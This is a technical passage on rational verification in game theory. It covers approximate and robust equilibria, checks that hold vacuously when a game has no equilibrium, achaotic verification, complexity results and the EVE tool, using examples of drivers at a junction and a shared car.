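The error enters twice because the model's value for one option can be too low while its value for another is too high. For example, the value of crossing first might be 0.05 too low and the value of waiting 0.05 too high, so a driver who is truly indifferent appears to lose 0.1 by crossing first.

Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also prove that every 2δ-equilibrium of the model is a 4δ-equilibrium of the true game. This limits false alarms, because any counterexample the check finds is at least close to rational behaviour.

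The converse matters for the existential check. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that every equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the true game. If an authority recommends an equilibrium of its estimated game to everyone, nobody can gain more than 2δ by ignoring it.

Payoff errors alone allow fewer collisions than the figure of 3.7% suggests. An epsilon-equilibrium lets a driver occasionally take an action much worse than the best one, as long as the average loss is small. In a true equilibrium, every action a driver uses is a best reply, so its payoff in the model is within 2δ of the best. Game theorists call a profile with this stricter property a well-supported epsilon-equilibrium. With δ = 0.05, either one driver never goes and they cannot collide, or each goes with probability at most 2.1/13, which limits the collision rate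 to 2.6%. A verifier concerned only with payoff errors can use the stricter definition and avoid some false alarms.

To estimate δ, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues estimate payoffs by running a simulator many times, and bound all the errors at once with high probability. Suppose chance events in a simulator can move a driver's payoff anywhere between −10 and 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound they use, about 166,000 runs of each of the four profiles bring all eight payoff errors below 0.05 with 95% confidence. One of their algorithms needs far fewer runs because it stops sampling payoffs it has already estimated well enough. But more runs reduce only the sampling error, so they do not correct a simulator with the wrong value for how much drivers dislike waiting. And no value of δ covers an action that the model leaves out.

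### Guarantees that survive a small epsilon

Consider a one-shot game with finitely many players and actions, and let f be a quantity that varies continuously with the players' action probabilities, such as the collision probability. If f(σ) < c in every exact equilibrium, then there is some ε > 0 for which f(σ) < c in every epsilon-equilibrium too.

Suppose there were no such ε. Then for each k = 1, 2, 3, … the game would have a 1/k-equilibrium σₖ with f(σₖ) ≥ c. The set of mixed profiles is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of these profiles converges to a profile σ. The gain from switching varies continuously with the profile, so nobody can gain by switching at σ, which makes σ an exact equilibrium. Since f is also continuous, f(σ) ≥ c, which contradicts the assumption that f is below c at every exact equilibrium.

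The bound has to be strict. At the junction, "collision probability at most 4/169" holds in every exact equilibrium, but for every positive ε it fails in some ε-equilibrium. The argument also gives no value for ε, which may be tiny. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes that an ε-equilibrium need not be near any exact equilibrium. Suppose driver 2 pays a fine of 2.05 for going. Waiting is then dominant for driver 2, and (Go, Wait) is the only exact equilibrium. But at (Wait, Go), driver 2 loses only 0.05 by going instead of waiting, so the opposite outcome is a 0.05-equilibrium.

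With unbounded choices, even the existence of a safe ε can fail. *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (2020) compares the exact equilibria with the profiles that remain approximate equilibria however small the error becomes, and shows that the exact ones are always among them. Approximate equilibria can also drift off without limit as ε shrinks, as in an example from Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*. A leader chooses a number a₀, and two followers then choose efforts a₁ and a₂, which can be any numbers from 0 up. Each follower receives

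x = a₁a₂ / ((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)),

and the leader receives 4a₀ − a₀² − 2xa₀. If one follower makes any effort, the other always gains by trying harder, so the only exact equilibrium is the one in which neither tries at all. The leader would then choose a₀ = 2 and expect 4.

But two followers who both try very hard have almost nothing left to gain. If each chooses (1 − ε)/ε, the profile is an epsilon-equilibrium and x is close to 1. The leader who chose 2 then receives about 0, and no choice of a₀ guarantees much more than 1, however small ε is. The exact check covers only the case where neither follower makes any effort, which is the least natural behaviour in this game because both would prefer almost anything else.

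### Designing a system with a margin

A designer who optimizes against exact best replies may choose a system that works only if the model is exactly right. *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (Balachander, Guha and Raskin, 2020) studies this problem for a program, the leader, that announces its strategy to one follower. The game continues forever, and each player cares about their long-run average payoff. The adversarial Stackelberg value is the highest average the leader can guarantee when the follower plays whichever best reply is worst for the leader.

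In the paper's main example, the leader chooses L or R. After L, the follower has one reply worth 10 to each player and another worth 9 to the follower and 0 to the leader. A rational follower picks the first, so the leader should choose L, which is worth 10, over R, which is worth 8. If each payoff in the model may be wrong by up to 0.6, the follower's true payoffs after L could be 9.45 and 9.55 instead of 10 and 9. The follower then prefers the second reply, and the leader gets about 0 instead of 10. R still gives the leader at least 7.4 whatever the errors.

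For any amount, Balachander and colleagues construct a game in which a small payoff error makes the leader lose more than that amount, and another in which a slightly suboptimal reply by the follower does. In a zero-sum game, payoff errors of up to δ reduce the leader's payoff by at most δ, and a follower's mistakes only help the leader. A check that treats people as opponents is therefore robust to both kinds of error, unlike a check based on their interests.

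Their remedy is to choose a strategy by its worst result against all epsilon-best responses. Write V(σ₀, ε) for that result when the leader plays σ₀. They prove two theorems about every game whose payoffs differ from the model's by less than δ:

- Against exact best replies, σ₀ guarantees the leader more than V(σ₀, 2δ) − δ.
- If V(σ₀, 2δ + ε) > c, then σ₀ guarantees the leader more than c − δ against every epsilon-best response.

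The 2δ arises for the same reason as before, and the final δ appears because the leader's own payoffs may also be wrong. In the example, a tolerance of 1.2 allows the bad reply to L, so V is 0 for L and 8 for R, and the leader chooses R.

Protection against payoff errors does not guarantee protection against careless replies. Suppose a follower prefers one activity to another by more than any payoff error could reverse. A follower who tolerates a small loss can still spend a small share of the time on the other activity, which greatly lowers the leader's average payoff if that activity is disastrous for the leader. Protection against careless replies does, however, guarantee protection against payoff errors, so the method relaxes the replies and not just the payoffs.

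Balachander and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes the result the leader needs and computes the largest ε for which some strategy still achieves it. In one of their games, the best guarantee is 1 − ε, so a leader who needs more than 0.7 can tolerate any ε below 0.3. The designer can then judge whether people are likely to be that careless.

For one-shot games, *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) defines an inducibility gap, which indicates how strongly a leader can steer a follower. It is the largest Δ such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. If a self-driving car at the junction always waits, going is better for the other driver by 2, and if it always goes, waiting is better by 11. The gap is the smaller of these margins, 2, so for any ε below 2 the car can leave the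 other driver with only one action within ε of the best.

With many followers, the designer again faces a choice of equilibrium. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, model a leader who prepares for the worst ε-equilibrium among infinitely many identical followers. If the leader's model is slightly wrong, the resulting loss may not shrink to zero as the model's error does. The leader has to prepare for a larger ε than the followers have, as the sum 2δ + ε would suggest.

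A tolerance does not make it safe to assume the best equilibrium. In another example from Li and colleagues, the leader chooses between two options, and under each the two followers have two exact equilibria. The first option gives the leader −4 or −6, and the second gives −2 or −200. A leader who assumes the best equilibrium picks the second option, expecting −2. But the equilibrium that gives the leader −200 gives each follower 100 instead of 1, so the followers would choose it. A leader who plans for the worst equilibrium picks the first option and loses at most 6.

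### Miscoordination is not a small mistake

Drivers who follow different equilibria can both go and collide, and a small ε does not account for this. At (Go, Go) each driver would gain 11 by waiting, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 11. If driver 1 always goes and driver 2 follows the mixed equilibrium, they collide 15% of the time, and the required ε is about 1.7. Each driver's strategy is a best reply to what that driver expects, but the expectations are wrong, and the resulting loss can be as large as any in the game.

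Raising ε to 11 would make the collision an ε-equilibrium, but it would do the same for every other profile, because no driver can gain more than 11 by switching. The universal check would then be the same as the worst-case check.

A moderate increase in ε adds the wrong profiles first. In the version of the game where drivers can also block the junction or take a detour, two drivers who both block it each receive −3, and either could get −1 by taking the detour, a gain of 2. At ε = 2 the check therefore includes this profile, although no rational driver would choose to block, and still excludes the collision that two rational drivers can cause. The possible gain measures how much a driver loses by making a mistake, but it is weak evidence of how easily people make that mistake. A verifier worried about miscoordination should instead check every combination of equilibrium strategies or every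 rationalizable profile, and can add a small ε to either check to allow for payoff errors.

### Choosing epsilon

The derivation above suggests adding 2δ, for errors in the payoffs, to the largest loss that people would not notice or would not bother to avoid. The size of that loss depends on the people involved. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) cites research that attributes near-optimal choices to a preference for the status quo and to a focus on the differences that matter most. Neither explanation gives the size of the loss for drivers at a junction.

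Theory gives a reason to use a positive ε but doesn't determine its size. Brandl and Brandt show that for every positive ε, if a rule for predicting play satisfies their axioms for Nash equilibrium closely enough and treats actions alike whatever their names, it returns only ε-equilibria. An engineer would still have to measure how closely people satisfy the axioms.

It is often easier to start from the claim and find its tolerance, the largest ε at which it holds. At the junction, "collision probability at most 5%" holds up to an ε of about 0.2. Crossing first is worth 1 point more than crossing second, so the claim fails if drivers disregard a fifth of that difference, which seems quite likely when they are tired or talking. If driver 2 pays a fine of 3 for going, the highest collision probability falls to ε/14 for small ε, and the claim holds up to an ε of 0.7. Fines of 2.05 and 3 look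 equally good if we check only exact equilibria, but comparing their tolerances shows how much safer the larger fine is.

An ε that is too high makes the check reject good systems. A small increase in ε can sharply raise the number of profiles that qualify as approximate equilibria, as Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate with matching pennies, the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With payoffs of 1 and −1, none of the four pure profiles qualifies until ε reaches 2, when all of them do. A designer whose estimate of ε is close to such a jump should leave a margin.

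Adding players can also greatly increase the number of approximate equilibria. Suppose 50 people each have two actions, and all payoffs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average the game has one exact pure equilibrium, but about 6,000 pure epsilon-equilibria at ε = 0.1. Pradelski and Tarbush show that, in games of this kind, a pure epsilon-equilibrium almost certainly exists for any fixed ε > 0 once there are enough players. Approximate equilibria therefore help when an exact one may not exist, but a claim about every epsilon-equilibrium then has to hold in thousands of profiles, many of which may never occur. Real games have more structure than random ones, so the number may grow more slowly.

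A single ε is also a crude way to describe errors that differ in size between payoffs. An engineer may know quite precisely how drivers value a few seconds' delay but only roughly how bad they consider a crash. If the crash payoff could be anywhere from −5 to −15, then δ is 5 and the verifier has to check 10-equilibria, in which the collision probability can reach 92%. Checking the exact equilibria for every crash payoff in that range gives a much lower maximum of about 6%. This occurs in the mixed equilibrium when drivers value a crash at −5 and go a quarter of the time, and any heavier penalty gives a lower rate. The verifier can therefore vary the uncertain payoff directly and keep ε for the small errors that remain.

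## Games with no exact equilibrium

A property fails the universal check only if some equilibrium violates it, so every property passes if the game has no equilibrium. A system can therefore pass because its users have no stable way to behave, which is not evidence that it is safe. One way to repair the check is to apply it to approximate equilibria.

### Claims about an empty set

*Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) writes the universal check as an implication: for every strategy profile, if the profile is a Nash equilibrium, then its outcome meets the specification. If a game has no equilibrium, the implication is true for any specification because its first half is always false, so the guarantee is vacuous.

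Matching pennies is the standard example. Suppose two drivers each leave the junction by the north or south road, without seeing which the other takes. Driver 2 is a police officer trying to stop driver 1, who wants to get away.

| | Driver 2: North | Driver 2: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: North** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Driver 1: South** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In each of the four profiles, one driver loses but would have won by taking the other road, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The claim "the officer stops driver 1" and its negation therefore both pass the universal check, as does "both cars end up in the river", which is false in all four profiles. All three claims fail the existential check.

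The game still has no pure equilibrium when it is repeated. Suppose the drivers choose a road every day. Driver 1 wants to get away infinitely often, and the officer wants to stop driver 1 every day from some day on. Exactly one of them succeeds in any run. Under pure strategies, the history so far determines each day's choice, so the one who failed could have switched to a strategy that counters the other's choice every day.

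If the verifier allows mixed strategies, the one-day game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each driver takes each road half the time. The claim that the officer stops driver 1 with probability at most 60% passes because it is true in that equilibrium. The claims that driver 1 certainly gets away and that the officer certainly stops driver 1 now both fail.

### Checking that an equilibrium exists

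A universal result should come with a non-emptiness check, which tests whether the game has any equilibrium. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) lists it as a third decision problem alongside E-Nash and A-Nash. With pure strategies, a verifier can answer all three questions by running the existential check once on φ and once on ¬φ.

| Some equilibrium satisfies φ | Some equilibrium violates φ | Conclusion |
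|---|---|---|
| yes | no | φ holds in every equilibrium, and at least one exists |
| yes | yes | φ depends on which equilibrium people reach |
| no | yes | φ fails in every equilibrium |
| no | no | the game has no equilibrium |

A verifier who runs only the second search can't tell the first row from the last.

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows how an algorithm can check for an equilibrium when players' goals have a common form, in which certain events must keep happening forever if certain others do. An equilibrium exists exactly when the game has a run that ends in a repeating cycle and in which, if a player who misses their goal had acted differently at any step, the others could have kept that player from the goal from then on. The daily chase has goals of this form but no such run. Every run has a loser, and neither driver can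 be sure of blocking the other, because any pure strategy used as a punishment can be countered.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) converts a game with many players and simultaneous moves into a game between two players who take turns. Each equilibrium of the original game becomes a winning strategy in the two-player game, so if no such strategy exists, the original game has no equilibrium.

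Whether a tool finds an equilibrium can also depend on how it represents strategies. Two models are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, so they describe the same observable behaviour. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that some tools may find an equilibrium in one of two bisimilar models and none in the other. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* shows that this cannot happen in two-player games where the players' goals depend only on observable behaviour. With three or more players, a tool may find no equilibrium because of how an engineer built the model rather than because of anything about the people in it.

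### Which games always have an equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Pradelski and Tarbush note that without mixed strategies, an equilibrium is guaranteed only in certain classes of games. One is potential games, such as the network cost-sharing game described earlier, where users who switch one at a time to save money must eventually stop. Another is supermodular games, in which each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it.

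Outside such classes, games often have no pure equilibrium. In games with many players and independent random payoffs, the probability that one exists approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The other 37% would pass a universal check of any specification, because they have no equilibrium that could violate it. Almost all games of this kind have an approximate pure equilibrium if we allow a small ε, but Pradelski and Tarbush find that random zero-sum games with many players and enough actions almost never do.

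Verifiers usually work with games that unfold over time. In a concurrent game, players move simultaneously at each step. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) says that pure equilibria in these games "may not exist, or multiple equilibria may exist". In a turn-based game, players move one at a time and see each other's moves. If the officer sees which road driver 1 takes before choosing, the officer follows, and the game has an equilibrium.

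The same idea works for turn-based games with omega-regular goals, meaning goals that finite automata can recognise, including everything expressible in LTL. From any point in such a game, either a player can force their goal or the others can together block it. Suppose everyone who can force their goal does so. A player who still misses their goal was never in a position to force it. If that player deviates, the others can block them, so nobody gains by deviating. Ummels proved the stronger result that these games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

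| Kind of game | Equilibrium | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, finite, mixed strategies | Nash | yes |
| Simultaneous moves, pure strategies | Nash | no |
| Turn-based, omega-regular goals | subgame perfect | yes |
| Turn-based, discounted payoffs | subgame perfect | yes |
| Turn-based, long-run average payoffs | Nash | yes |
| Turn-based, long-run average payoffs | subgame perfect | no |

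The last four rows assume a finite game graph and pure strategies. A row that guarantees a subgame-perfect equilibrium also guarantees a Nash equilibrium, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is one. The last row matters to a verifier who switches to subgame-perfect equilibria to exclude empty threats, because the switch may leave no equilibrium.

### A game that loses all its equilibria

In *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, Brice, Raskin and Van den Bogaard (2022) explain a small example of the last row. In story form, Alice and Bob share a car and take turns deciding whether to keep sharing it or stop for good. Each cares only about their long-run average daily payoff. Leader, the player who represents the system, makes no decisions in this game and always receives 0.

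| What happens | Alice | Bob | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and consider any of Bob's turns. If neither player ever stopped, Alice would do better by stopping. If Alice stopped first, Bob would do better by stopping now. So Bob must stop at some point. But then Alice should never stop, because waiting for Bob earns her 2 instead of 1. And if Alice never stops, Bob should not stop either, because sharing forever earns him 3 instead of 2. This contradicts the conclusion that Bob must stop.

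The claim "Leader receives more than 1" is false in every run of this game, but it passes the universal check over subgame-perfect equilibria because the game has none. It fails the same check over Nash equilibria, which do exist. In one of them, Alice stops at once because Bob threatens never to stop.

The trouble comes from using long-run averages, because stopping after a million days gives the same average as stopping today, but never stopping gives a different one. With discounted payoffs, in which later days count for less, events in the distant future hardly matter, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists. For example, if each day counts 10% less than the day before, Alice can plan to stop on every fourth of her turns, and Bob on his turn just before each of those. If Alice passes up one of her stopping turns, she has to wait seven days for Bob to stop. The 2 points a day she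 gets after he stops are then worth only 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96 to her, less than the 1 she gets by stopping. On her other turns, Bob will stop soon enough that she does better by waiting.

### Responses that are as rational as possible

The same three researchers proposed a fix in *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games*. They call it the "temptation of chaos" when a system can pass the check by leaving people with no rational response. Their alternative, achaotic rational verification, requires the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible. Where no exact equilibrium exists, it uses epsilon-equilibria.

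For a single program σ₀, let R(σ₀, ε) be the set of responses by the other players that form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with σ₀ held fixed. The claim that Leader's payoff exceeds a threshold t passes the achaotic check if there is some ε ≥ 0 such that

- R(σ₀, ε) is not empty, and
- Leader's payoff exceeds t for every response in R(σ₀, ε).

The first condition prevents the claim from passing merely because no response exists. Raising ε can only add responses, so the claim is easiest to satisfy at the smallest ε for which a response exists. The paper proves that this smallest ε always exists in games with long-run average payoffs.

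In the car-sharing game this value is 1. Suppose Alice and Bob each plan to stop whenever they have a turn. Alice could gain 1 by continuing to share, because Bob would then stop and she would receive 2 rather than 1. Bob can't gain by continuing, because Alice would then stop and he would receive 1 rather than 2. No smaller ε works, because each step in the argument against an exact equilibrium relied on a player gaining a full point. At ε = 1 Leader still receives 0, so the claim that Leader receives more than 1 now fails, as it should.

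The repaired check can be much stricter than the Nash check. The claim "somebody eventually stops" holds in every Nash equilibrium of this game but fails the achaotic check. If both players always go on sharing, Alice could gain only 1 by stopping, so sharing forever is also a response at ε = 1. Every possible run of this game can result from a subgame-perfect 1-equilibrium, so the achaotic check is no easier to pass here than a check against all behaviour.

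A design may also permit several programs. The original definition uses the same ε for all programs and requires only that at least one have a response. If one program has an exact equilibrium response and another has none, the check can use ε = 0, and the second program passes vacuously. Brice closes this gap in his doctoral thesis by judging each program at the smallest ε that gives it a response.

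If a program has an exact equilibrium response, the smallest ε is 0 and the achaotic check gives the same answer as the ordinary universal check. Brice shows that the two checks agree for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in turn-based games with omega-regular goals, discounted payoffs, or energy goals (where a player must never run out of a resource). With long-run average payoffs, they always agree for Nash equilibria but may differ for subgame-perfect ones.

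These results assume that the program has finite memory. Brice also describes a program with unlimited memory that rewards a user more the later they act, but not for waiting forever. Suppose a user who waits k days receives k/(k + 1), and one who never acts receives nothing. Waiting one more day is always better, so the user has no best response and any claim about best responses is vacuously true. For every positive ε, however, a long enough wait earns within ε of the upper limit of 1, so the achaotic check is not vacuous.

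### Certifying a system when the set is empty

Someone certifying a system should treat an empty equilibrium set as a missing result, because the model then provides no prediction of what people will do. The empty set may also be a warning. If drivers keep changing routes in reaction to one another, for example, that instability could cause accidents. The danger is greater when an algorithm designs the system, since a search for programs that pass the universal check may find one that passes because it leaves users with no equilibrium. Kupferman and Shenwald's requirement that an equilibrium exist prevents this.

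The next step is to find out why the equilibrium set is empty. If the verifier allowed only pure strategies, allowing mixed ones may produce an equilibrium, but the certifier then needs evidence that people are that unpredictable. Pradelski and Tarbush note that mixed strategies may lack foundations in some settings. If the model uses long-run averages but real users dislike waiting, discounted payoffs would describe them better and guarantee an equilibrium. In either case, the verifier has to run the universal check again on the corrected model.

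If the set is still empty, the smallest workable ε shows how far people are from having a stable response. If that value is too small for them to notice, the result is reasonable evidence. If it is large, somebody in every profile has a strong reason to change, so there is little basis for expecting people to settle on any of them. The one-day chase has the same payoffs as the earlier matching-pennies example, so with pure strategies its smallest ε is 2 and the check becomes a worst-case check.

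The certifier can also check every rationalizable profile, since a finite one-shot game always has at least one. In the chase, both roads are rationalizable for both drivers, so neither "The officer stops driver 1" nor its negation passes this check. That is the right result when nobody can predict which road either driver will take.

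## What the checks cost and what the tools compute

A person can solve the junction game by hand, but real systems have many more states, actions and users, so a verifier needs software. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of a game in the worst case. For some kinds of game, it grows so fast that a program can handle only a few players, and for others no algorithm can answer the question.

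### One-shot games

Both checks are easy in a one-shot game if players use only pure strategies. A program can go through every profile, test whether any player gains by switching, and check φ in each equilibrium it finds. For two drivers with 100 actions each, there are 10,000 profiles to go through. The running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the payoff table's size. But the table grows quickly with the number of players, and fifty drivers with two actions each have about 10¹⁵ profiles.

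Mixed strategies make the checks much harder, even with two players. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with certain properties, such as a high payoff for both players. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, obtained most of Gilboa and Zemel's results and several new ones from a single construction.

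The construction turns a logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several statements, such as "x₃ is true", to hold. Each player can name a statement, a variable or a clause, or choose a safe action f.

- If both players name statements that do not contradict each other, each receives 1. If the statements contradict each other, each loses 2.
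- Naming a variable pays off only against an opponent who mentions that variable less than 1/n of the time.
- Naming a clause pays off against an opponent whose statements never satisfy it.
- A player who chooses f receives 1 if the other does anything else, and the other loses 2. If both choose f, both receive 0.

If the puzzle has a solution, each player can pick one of its n statements at random, with equal probability. Each then receives 1, and neither gains by switching. The only other equilibrium is for both to choose f, and if the puzzle has no solution, that is the only equilibrium. An algorithm that could tell whether the game has an equilibrium worth 1 to each player could therefore solve the puzzle. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses has about 10³⁰ possible solutions to try, but the game built from it has 701 actions per player.

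The same game shows that the universal check is coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. If f is the only safe action and φ requires both players to choose it, then φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A developer can prove that a safe equilibrium exists by presenting one, and a critic can refute a universal claim by presenting an unsafe equilibrium. But a true universal claim may have no short proof, so a reviewer may have to repeat the whole search or trust the program that did it.

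The two checks would agree if the game had only one equilibrium, but deciding whether it has more than one is also NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and many large games are much easier. A verifier can also start with a stronger claim that takes less computation to check. With two players, a program can find the rationalizable actions in polynomial time and check φ in every combination of them, without computing any equilibria.

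### Why a tolerance may not help

A program that checks approximate equilibria does not have to find exact probabilities, but the search can still take many steps. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) explains that every two-player game has an epsilon-equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number n of available actions. A program can try all such small combinations to look for an epsilon-equilibrium with a stated property. This takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, which is less than exponential but more than any fixed power of n. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the exponent is in the hundreds.

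Deligkas and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better for any fixed ε below 1/8, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. Their proof assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that puzzles like the one above take exponential time to solve. One question they study is whether some epsilon-equilibrium gives player 1 at most a stated payoff. If the answer is no, player 1 receives more than that payoff in every epsilon-equilibrium.

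At the junction, an ε of 1/8 corresponds to 1.5 points, and at that tolerance the drivers can already collide 18% of the time. A verifier could avoid this hardness result only by choosing a larger tolerance, and most safety claims about the junction would then fail.

The condition on the equilibrium causes much of the difficulty. Known algorithms can find some ε-equilibrium of any two-player game in polynomial time for ε of about 0.34. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč, 2011) studies the task of finding one where the players' average payoff is also close to that of the best exact equilibrium. A simple algorithm succeeds at ε = 1/2, but for any smaller fixed ε the task is as hard as the hidden clique problem. That problem is to find a small secret group of people who all know one another in a large crowd where every other pair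 know each other with probability 1/2. Researchers know of no polynomial-time method when the group is very small. At the junction, ε = 1/2 would be 6 points, enough to allow collisions 58% of the time.

Private information can make equilibria even harder to find. For example, each driver might know whether there is a patient in their own car but not in the other. Austrin and colleagues prove that in games of this general kind, finding a pure ε-equilibrium is NP-hard at ε = 0.004, even if an exact pure equilibrium exists.

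### Goals that unfold over time

When players have LTL goals, the existential check, the universal check and the test for whether any equilibrium exists are all 2EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve them in doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion steps, and for n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Unlike the hardness results for one-shot games, this lower bound does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

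The double exponential comes from the length of the goals. For a model that lists its states explicitly, the time is polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of players. In their study of complexity, Gutierrez and colleagues show that simpler goals reduce the time a great deal. They consider long-run average payoffs and GR(1), a restricted kind of LTL formula of the form "if certain events keep happening forever, certain others do too".

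| Players' goals | Specification φ | Some equilibrium | Every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of players | polynomial for a fixed number of players |
| Long-run average | LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | GR(1) | NP-complete | in coNP |

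PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. Ordinary LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete too, so in the PSPACE rows of the table, taking players' incentives into account does not put the problems in a higher complexity class.

A safety property such as G ¬crash does not have the GR(1) form, because GR(1) describes only what happens infinitely often, and a single crash does not affect that. But an engineer can add a flag to the model that switches on at the first crash and never switches off. The system never crashes exactly when the flag is off infinitely often, which GR(1) can express. The flag at most doubles the number of states.

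These results assume that every player sees everything that happens. If three or more players see only part of it, whether an equilibrium exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every game. Drivers rarely see everything, so a verifier usually has to use a simplified model of what they know.

### Designing for every equilibrium costs more

In synthesis, the designer is still looking for a program and can't use the shortcut of running the existential check on ¬φ. The universal version requires a program for which every equilibrium response satisfies φ. Its negation is that every program has some equilibrium response that violates φ, which is not an existential synthesis problem.

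*The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) compares the existential and universal versions in games where players move one at a time. If each player only has to avoid certain states, the existential version is NP-complete and the universal one is PSPACE-complete. If each player wants to visit certain states infinitely often, the existential version takes polynomial time and the universal one is again PSPACE-complete. All four problems take polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. For LTL goals, both versions are 2EXPTIME-complete.

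A small example of theirs shows why the universal version needs different methods. In story form, a passenger stands on a dock and can board a ferry or stay. The ferry's designer wants the passenger to board, and the passenger wants to reach the other side. If the ferry never leaves, the passenger gains nothing by boarding, so staying on the dock is an equilibrium response and the designer fails. If the ferry is programmed to cross after the passenger boards, the passenger boards in every equilibrium.

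Staying on the dock is an equilibrium response to one program but not to the other, so an algorithm cannot make a single list of the passenger's equilibrium behaviour and then choose a program that handles all of it. Condurache and colleagues instead represent each program as an infinite tree of its possible reactions and construct an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that solve the problem.

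### Games with chance

A stochastic game includes random events, such as a sensor that sometimes fails. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) studies players who each try to maximise the probability of achieving an LTL goal. The existential question is whether φ holds with probability 1 in some pure equilibrium. The paper proves that this is undecidable even with three players who move one at a time. The proof encodes a simple computer as a game that has such an equilibrium exactly when the computer never halts, and no algorithm can decide that in general.

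The universal claim that φ has some chance of failing in every equilibrium is therefore undecidable too, because it is true exactly when no equilibrium satisfies φ with probability 1. A verifier would face this problem in trying to show that help has some chance of arriving in every equilibrium, with φ as "help never arrives".

The existential question becomes PSPACE-complete if strategies have no memory or limited memory, but a claim about every equilibrium then covers less behaviour. In one of Hyland and colleagues' examples, player 2 never achieves their goal in either of the two memoryless equilibria. Allowing a small amount of memory adds an equilibrium in which player 2 succeeds a third of the time. If player 2's goal were to damage the system, a check limited to memoryless strategies would miss that equilibrium.

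*ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) studies players who can randomise but cannot remember earlier play. The problem is to decide whether some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within a stated range. For exact equilibria, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The probabilities in such an equilibrium may be irrational or extremely small.

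Their algorithm allows an error of ε. If there is an exact equilibrium with payoffs in the range, it finds an ε-equilibrium with payoffs within ε of the range. It guesses a strategy profile, stores the probabilities as floating-point numbers to keep them short, and checks whether any player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The guessing still makes the algorithm very slow in the worst case, and Asadi and colleagues prove that even the approximate yes-or-no question is NP-hard.

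The algorithm can support the universal check despite its possible error. A verifier can set the range to cover unsafe outcomes, such as "the passenger's payoff is at most 0". If the algorithm finds nothing, no exact memoryless equilibrium is unsafe in this way. If it finds a profile, that may be a false alarm, because the profile may be only approximately an equilibrium or only approximately unsafe. For the existential check, the error can wrongly support a safety claim, because the algorithm may return a profile that just misses the safety requirement.

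### How EVE answers both checks

The Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a program by Gutierrez and colleagues, performs both checks for players with LTL goals and pure strategies. The engineer describes each player as a module with a list of permitted moves, and adds the players' goals and φ.

1. It converts each goal into an automaton that follows the run and keeps track of progress towards the goal. It combines these automata with the model of the system.
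2. For each player, it computes the punishment region, which contains every state from which the other players can together keep that player from the goal. To do this, it solves a two-player game between the player and everyone else.
3. It picks a set of players who will achieve their goals. It treats the rest as losers.
4. It removes every state outside a loser's punishment region, and every joint move from which a loser could escape that region by acting differently.
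5. It searches what is left for a run that satisfies φ and every winner's goal. If it finds none, it returns to step 3 with another set of winners.

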